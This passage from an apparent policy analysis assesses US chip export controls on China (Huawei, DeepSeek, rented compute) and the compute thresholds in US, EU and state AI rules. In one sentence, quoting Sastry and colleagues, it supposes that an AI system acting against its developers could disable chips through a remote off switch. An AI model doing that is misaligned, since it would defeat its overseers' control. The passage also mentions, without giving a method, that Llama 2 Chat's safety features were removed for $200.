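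The controls may still be helping Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's software improved over many years because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and exposed its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, since scarcity gives them a reason to work closely with its chips. It thinks this process is at an early stage, and says Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

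### The chips in use

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined how much computing power a developer can gather in one place, which production figures do not show. They used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, to count the cooling units on the roofs. They estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could draw. They then used sales records to infer which chips were inside.

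They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of the 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much.

The Horinger chips have only seven per cent of the leader's capacity, but if they ran for six months at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5's training run. The controls have put Chinese companies far behind the largest American sites, but they have not kept China below any fixed level of capability that American developers reached by 2025.

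That calculation assumes Huawei's chips can sustain a large training run, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reported that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, the system produced about 138 tokens per second for each stream, with a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. These figures come from DeepSeek, and most of the input was text stored from earlier requests, which greatly reduces the computation needed. They still show that a Chinese company can serve customers on Chinese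 chips. Using Ascend chips for this also frees Nvidia chips for training.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that the foreign computing power available to them remotely was equivalent to 1 million H100s that year. It forecast that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's total output for the year.

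### What DeepSeek's results showed

DeepSeek's models became the best-known argument against the controls. In December 2024 the company released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones, and reported that the training run had taken less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips and cost $5.6 million. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Many commentators concluded that Chinese developers no longer needed American chips, or that scarcity had forced them to become more efficient.

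However, V3 was trained on American chips, Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia sold this version of the H100 legally until October 2023, so V3 was a test of the first rule, with its loophole, rather than the revised one. Its success fits Heim's view that slower links would be only a modest handicap. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to reduce the time that chips sat idle waiting for data from one another, a useful innovation that the controls probably caused.

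The $5.6 million was the rental value of the chips for the final run. It did not include research, failed experiments or salaries. Buying 2,048 such chips at about $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million.

The saving in compute was also roughly in line with the general trend. By the standard approximation, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, since it used 37 billion of its weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. That 6.4-fold reduction amounts to halving the compute every eight months, the same rate that Epoch AI had estimated for language models in general. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, but a shortage of chips need not explain most of the gain. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips,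 not a lack of money.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in late 2026 are rough. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Amodei's estimate is slightly higher. Chinese chips are further behind, by about four years.

The formula for a leader's head start helps explain the difference. If Chinese developers had only a twenty-fifth of the American computing power, the same as the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, and computing power grew at the rates assumed earlier, they would trail by 16 to 19 months. Parekh attributes the small gap to rented chips, smuggled chips and training on the outputs of American models. Chip controls do not prevent that kind of training, so a small gap between models does not show that the restrictions failed to reduce China's computing power.

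### American companies

The forecast that lost sales would leave American research short of money has looked wrong so far. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. Demand elsewhere was so strong that the company could lose much of its Chinese business and still grow.

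Between their 2022 and 2024 financial years, Applied Materials increased research spending from about $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion, and Lam Research from $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion, although toolmakers had been expected to be more vulnerable. China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 31 to 42 per cent, as Chinese factories bought large amounts of equipment for older chips, which the controls allowed, and stocked up in case the rules became stricter. Those sales may have changed the timing of future losses without preventing them. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, doubled its revenue over the same two years, which is consistent with Chinese factories also starting to choose local suppliers.

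In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere found clearer damage when they looked at individual companies. They collected the dates on which the US government restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, and compared those firms' American suppliers with similar American companies that did not supply them. The suppliers' shares fell by an abnormal 2.5 per cent, or $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined, and over the next three years they did not replace lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* relies on the same study for its conclusion that affected firms are not finding new buyers.

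The study covers restrictions on named companies, most of them imposed before October 2022, rather than the later rules for all of China. Its results also do not confirm the forecast about research. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had not changed much. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicts that research spending would fall, but it models hypothetical cases such as a complete ban on chip sales to China.

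### Allies and minerals

Japan's new equipment controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, almost a year after the American rule. Chinese factories used the delay to build up a large stock of foreign tools. ASML's sales of machines to China rose from about €2.2 billion in 2022 to about €9 billion in 2024, as the company filled orders for types that the Dutch government still allowed. Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier years. When American firms had to stop selling to a Chinese company, its other foreign suppliers earned more.

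China retaliated with increasingly broad export controls of its own. From August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths, and that October it announced much broader controls. The 2025 measures were a response to American tariffs as well as to the chip controls.

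Factories in the United States and Europe ran out of magnets after China withheld rare earths. In November 2025, Washington agreed to suspend a new export rule on subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, while Beijing suspended its October measures. China had shown that it could obtain a concession on export controls by threatening supplies, though Allen may still be right that withholding rare earths will not benefit China in the long run.

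### Reversals in Washington

American policy changed direction several times after President Trump took office in January 2025:

- April 2025: the government required licences for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.
- May 2025: it withdrew a rule from President Biden's last week in office that would have limited chip exports to most of the world.
- July 2025: it said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in August arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue.
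- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 set the conditions.
- November 2026: the government restricted remote access.

The H200 decision was potentially the largest of these changes. According to a report summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would help Chinese models catch up. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would have supplied more than three times as much computing power as all the chips Huawei made that year. Beijing limited the effect by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so the shortage in China was partly the government's choice.

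The rule of 19 November 2026 addresses the rented chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for a large group of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would divert chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments. If officials enforce it, the rule could remove a source of computing power larger than Huawei's annual output. It is too recent to have had a measurable effect on Chinese models.

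### The missing comparison

Judging what the controls achieved means guessing how China would have developed without them. Huawei might have grown more slowly if its customers could still buy from Nvidia, or faster if TSMC could still make its chips.

Researchers can sometimes do better than guess. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of 59 categories of goods with military uses, after removing 18 others from a draft list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the exempt ones. The effect of the rule is the difference between two changes:

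effect = (after − before, restricted goods) − (after − before, exempt goods)

The companies that lost access raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the others. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as China's general growth. Among the Chinese suppliers of the companies that lost access, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

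This is the best evidence that export controls can stimulate the industry they target, but it does not show that the industry catches up. Patents measure effort better than capability. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries still fell by more than half, so Chinese companies did not simply replace American goods with imports from other countries. Many of the goods restricted in 2007 were also far easier to make than an extreme ultraviolet machine. The 2022 controls have no such comparison group because they applied to the whole Chinese advanced-chip industry at once.

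The changing rules make the controls even harder to evaluate. Chinese developers could buy H800s until October 2023, foreign high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, and H20s for most of the time until April 2025. They could rent almost any chip until November 2026. A Chinese model released in 2025 might depend on hardware from several of these periods, so its quality cannot show whether a strict rule applied consistently from the start would have worked.

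People who say the controls backfired mean different things. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from a Washington policy institute, cites the $130 billion loss and a study of Chinese innovation from 2007 to 2019 as signs that the policy is "boomeranging". Both effects can be real even if China has far less computing power than it would have had without the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges the controls by the gap in computing power between the United States and China, and by that test they have done well since 2023. Someone who wanted them to stop China's progress altogether would call them a failure, though CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that they could only slow it.

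### The forecasts so far

The table's last column shows the level of confidence that evidence through December 2026 supports the stated outcome. Several forecasts run until late 2027.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower links add only 10–30% to training costs | Probably right; DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s | Medium |
| China recovers within two to five years | Partly right; SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips in quantity, but with foreign tools | Medium |
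| China replaces Nvidia | Partly right at home, where Nvidia lost its market; Huawei makes under 4% as much computing power | High on output, medium on market share |
| China replaces ASML | Not yet, and Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese machines before 2030 | High |
| American research suffers | Wrong so far; Nvidia and the main toolmakers spent more | High for Nvidia, medium for toolmakers |
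| Foreign firms design out American technology | Little sign of it outside China | Medium |
| Japan and the Netherlands stay out | Wrong; both adopted controls in 2023 | High |
| China retaliates strongly | Right, though tariffs were also a cause | High |
| China makes 40% of older chips by the end of 2025 | Unclear; output grew, but estimates of the share define "older" differently | Low |
| Chinese toolmakers stay below 5% of the market at 28 nanometres | Probably wrong, given Naura's growth | Low |
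| The gap in chips widens each year | Right for chips made in China since 2025; rented and imported chips narrowed the gap in practice | Medium |

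## How the first compute rules treated the doubts

Export controls limit who can buy chips. At the end of 2023 the United States and the European Union also settled on rules that depended on how much compute a developer used to train a model. The wording of these rules is only indirect evidence of which doubts had reached the drafters, because a clause that answers a critic may have been written for another reason.

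### The American order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from:

- Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report current and planned training, their protection of the weights against theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.
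- Owners of large computing clusters, who had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.
- American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The numbers were provisional. The commerce secretary was to replace them and then update them "as needed on a regular basis".

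Until the secretary set other criteria, cloud companies had to report a foreign customer only if the training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, which would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. A customer who rented a whole cluster of 16,000 H100s for six months could therefore pass 10²⁶ operations without being reported.

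The biological threshold was the order's clearest answer to the doubt about small specialised models. It was still too high to cover AlphaFold 2, which took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The higher threshold would have applied to a general model that had learned biology from ordinary text.

### The European act

EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. It covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

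Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the American threshold and about half of what GPT-4 took. Recital 111, in the act's explanatory preamble, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The recital adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

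Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware brings more developers above it, which is a reason to raise it if the rule is meant for only a few.

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that this does not mean "a fixed level of capabilities". The definition largely commits the EU to a standard that moves with the frontier, as proponents of compute governance had recommended. A model with a dangerous ability can therefore fall outside the definition once better models exist,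 even though the ability is as dangerous as before.

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from supplying technical documentation to officials or to companies that build on their models, unless the models carry systemic risk. Developers of models above the threshold may still publish the weights, so the act did not create the closed system Howard feared. But protecting a model against theft makes little sense once anyone can download it.

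### Each doubt in the two texts

| Doubt | US order | EU act |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Deferred; officials could revise the numbers | Deferred; the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary |
| Cheaper hardware | Deferred in the same way | Deferred; hardware is a named reason to amend |
| Scattered training | Partly met; model reports covered it, but cluster reports did not | Met on paper; all training counts, wherever it happens |
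| Small specialised models | Partly met, for biology | No provision in the rules for general-purpose models |
| More computation at use | No provision in the thresholds | Deferred to individual designation |
| Privacy | Partly met, through high thresholds | Largely avoided; no monitoring of chips or cloud customers |
| Concentration of power | Partly met; reports instead of licences | Partly met; no licences, and lighter duties for smaller open models |

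Neither text gave officials a way to find a developer who did not report. European developers estimate their own training compute, and the guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. This self-reporting is adequate for a company that sells its models openly, but it does not help officials find secret projects, which were the reason distributed training and unregistered chips seemed dangerous.

The American order's thresholds protected the privacy of individuals and small companies by keeping them out of the AI reports. But the order also called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify every foreign account holder and keep their payment details and internet addresses, however little computing power the customer used. The purpose was to fight cyberattacks in general, but critics of compute governance had warned about this kind of broad record-keeping.

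### What proponents said before and after

In early 2023, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues criticised a British plan to spend more on computing because it ignored how people might use it. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which had Heim, Anderljung and Sastry among its five contributors, asked the government to explore mandatory reporting of training runs above a "very high" threshold, possibly followed by licences, and suggested a voluntary trial with companies. It also proposed that cloud companies check their largest customers and that researchers meet stricter conditions to get more time on a planned public computing facility.

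The response described compute as "centralised, easily quantified, and hard to duplicate". It did not mention that the compute needed for a given capability was falling, that chips were getting cheaper, that developers might spread out their training, or that customer checks could threaten privacy. But it was only four pages long, and Heim discussed most of these problems in his interview that June. The omissions are therefore better evidence of what proponents told ministers than of what they believed.

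The proponents' fullest statement, by Sastry and colleagues, appeared in February 2024, after both the American order and the European agreement. Shavit had cited it in March 2023 as forthcoming. It included a chapter on limitations and safeguards. Sastry and colleagues called compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could help "entrench authoritarian regimes", and cited Howard and Thierer on threats to privacy and on the danger of concentrated power.

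Sastry and colleagues conceded some problems that critics had not raised. If officials leaked the amount of compute behind a model, rivals would learn how much they had to invest to match it. A remote off switch in a chip could let hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, disable important computers. The paper also described a scheme in which several parties would have to approve a large training run before the chips would start, and pointed out that each party with a veto could gain enormous power over new technology.

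They also accepted that a rule about training could miss dangers that arise afterwards. Researchers had used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. But the chapter left out the gains from using more computation for each answer, even though Davidson and colleagues had measured them in a December 2023 paper that Anderljung and Sastry had commented on.

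On efficiency, they wrote that progress in hardware and software "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms", and that society would then have to use the most powerful models to build defences against what people could do with "ungovernable" compute. They called training on huge numbers of scattered gaming cards "currently technically infeasible". Within the year, a model called INTELLECT-1 had been trained over the internet, though on data-centre chips.

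The chapter ends with five safeguards:

1. Leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone. Data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022.
2. Protect privacy through technology. Ideally, a regulator would learn only whether a computation had obeyed the rules.
3. Restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
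4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write legal protections into the rules, such as public consultation, independent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts.

To show that the American order met the first condition, Sastry and colleagues argued that no individual or university would reach its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. But in their footnote, they calculated the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's, which used only a fifth as much compute. Under their own assumptions about chip speed and rental prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost over $500 million, which makes their argument stronger than they realised.

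Neither the European act nor the American order set a yearly review. The European act gives developers more legal protection. A developer can argue that its model does not belong among the most advanced. Before the Commission rejects that argument, the developer can see a draft of the decision and respond to it. If the Commission has designated the model as one of the most advanced, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The reporting section of the American order contained no comparable procedure.

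### Hooker and the case for a filter

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of the new thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her central argument, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

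The 2026 paper lists the main gaps in such thresholds: using more compute when running a model, distillation, and fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Critics had raised all of these before either government acted, and Hooker later used them to criticise the resulting rules.

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the opposing case in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Their paper first appeared two months before Hooker's, so only the revised version of August 2024 could serve as a reply. They agreed that thresholds were imperfect and called them "one tool among many". Compute would be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, followed by tests of what those models could do. A first filter need not be exact, so *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) can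 support thresholds while calling them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

Both sides thus accepted that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they disagreed in practice about the filter's mistakes. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra tests and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, officials have no reason to look at it. Heim and Koessler's defence is convincing for the first mistake, but it addresses the second only if governments have some other way to notice dangerous models trained with little compute.

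Heim and Koessler thought "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, might be a more accurate measure. Regulators would first have to agree on how fast methods improve. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, one operation after three years is worth 28 at the start. At the slower rate Patel and Han measured in small training runs, it is worth only seven, so the threshold would differ fourfold depending on which study regulators used.

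Counting the computation a model uses after release would be harder still. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, the same model could then be above or below the threshold depending on what its users did with it.

### Repeal in Washington and new laws in the states

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The federal threshold had lasted less than 15 months. It ended because the government changed, so its repeal does not show whether better methods would have made it useless.

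A later federal order, number 14409, takes a different approach by addressing what models can do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it directs agencies to assess how advanced models could help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace.

California wrote the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations into state law, though not at the first attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law with the same compute threshold.

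SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models' safety and report serious incidents. It reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small competitors from most of the cost. Its compute threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. But Newsom's objection applies to it as much as to the bill he vetoed, and by the estimate Rahman used, even GPT-5 would fall below the threshold.

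New York's legislature tried to deal with copying in its RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That threshold would have excluded a project like Alpaca, but not a company that copied a leading model on a large scale. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

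### Europe's unchanged number

Little more than a year after the agreement, an important model fell below the European threshold. DeepSeek V3, which rivalled leading American models in December 2024, took about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It could have entered the group only if its capabilities qualified it on other grounds or the Commission designated it individually.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which are not legally binding, call training compute an "imperfect proxy". Under their counting rules, a developer that uses a model to generate 100 training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. The total therefore includes much of the heavy inference used to train reasoning models. Computation used to generate publicly accessible examples does not count, so a developer might be able to lower its total by publishing its examples.

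The guidelines also explicitly exclude the compute used to train the "teacher" model in distillation, so the Commission had clearly considered distillation but chose not to close this gap.

The rules treat fine-tuning similarly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This exempts thousands of small companies that adapt existing models, but also anyone who spends $200 removing a model's safety features.

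The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. With the American order gone, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

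Governments have mostly pressed the Commission to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of Sastry's co-authors, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold.

One reason to raise a fixed compute threshold is that the number of models above it grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A rule meant for a handful of developers would then cover many whose models were far from the frontier. But raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would only halve the number of models covered, and the new threshold would be 30 times DeepSeek V3's training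 compute.

In April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act that spring, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The threshold in the amended act is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

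The Commission planned to review the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, lists the review among that year's priorities but reports that the Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will rely more on those criteria, because they are its main way of covering capable models trained with little compute.
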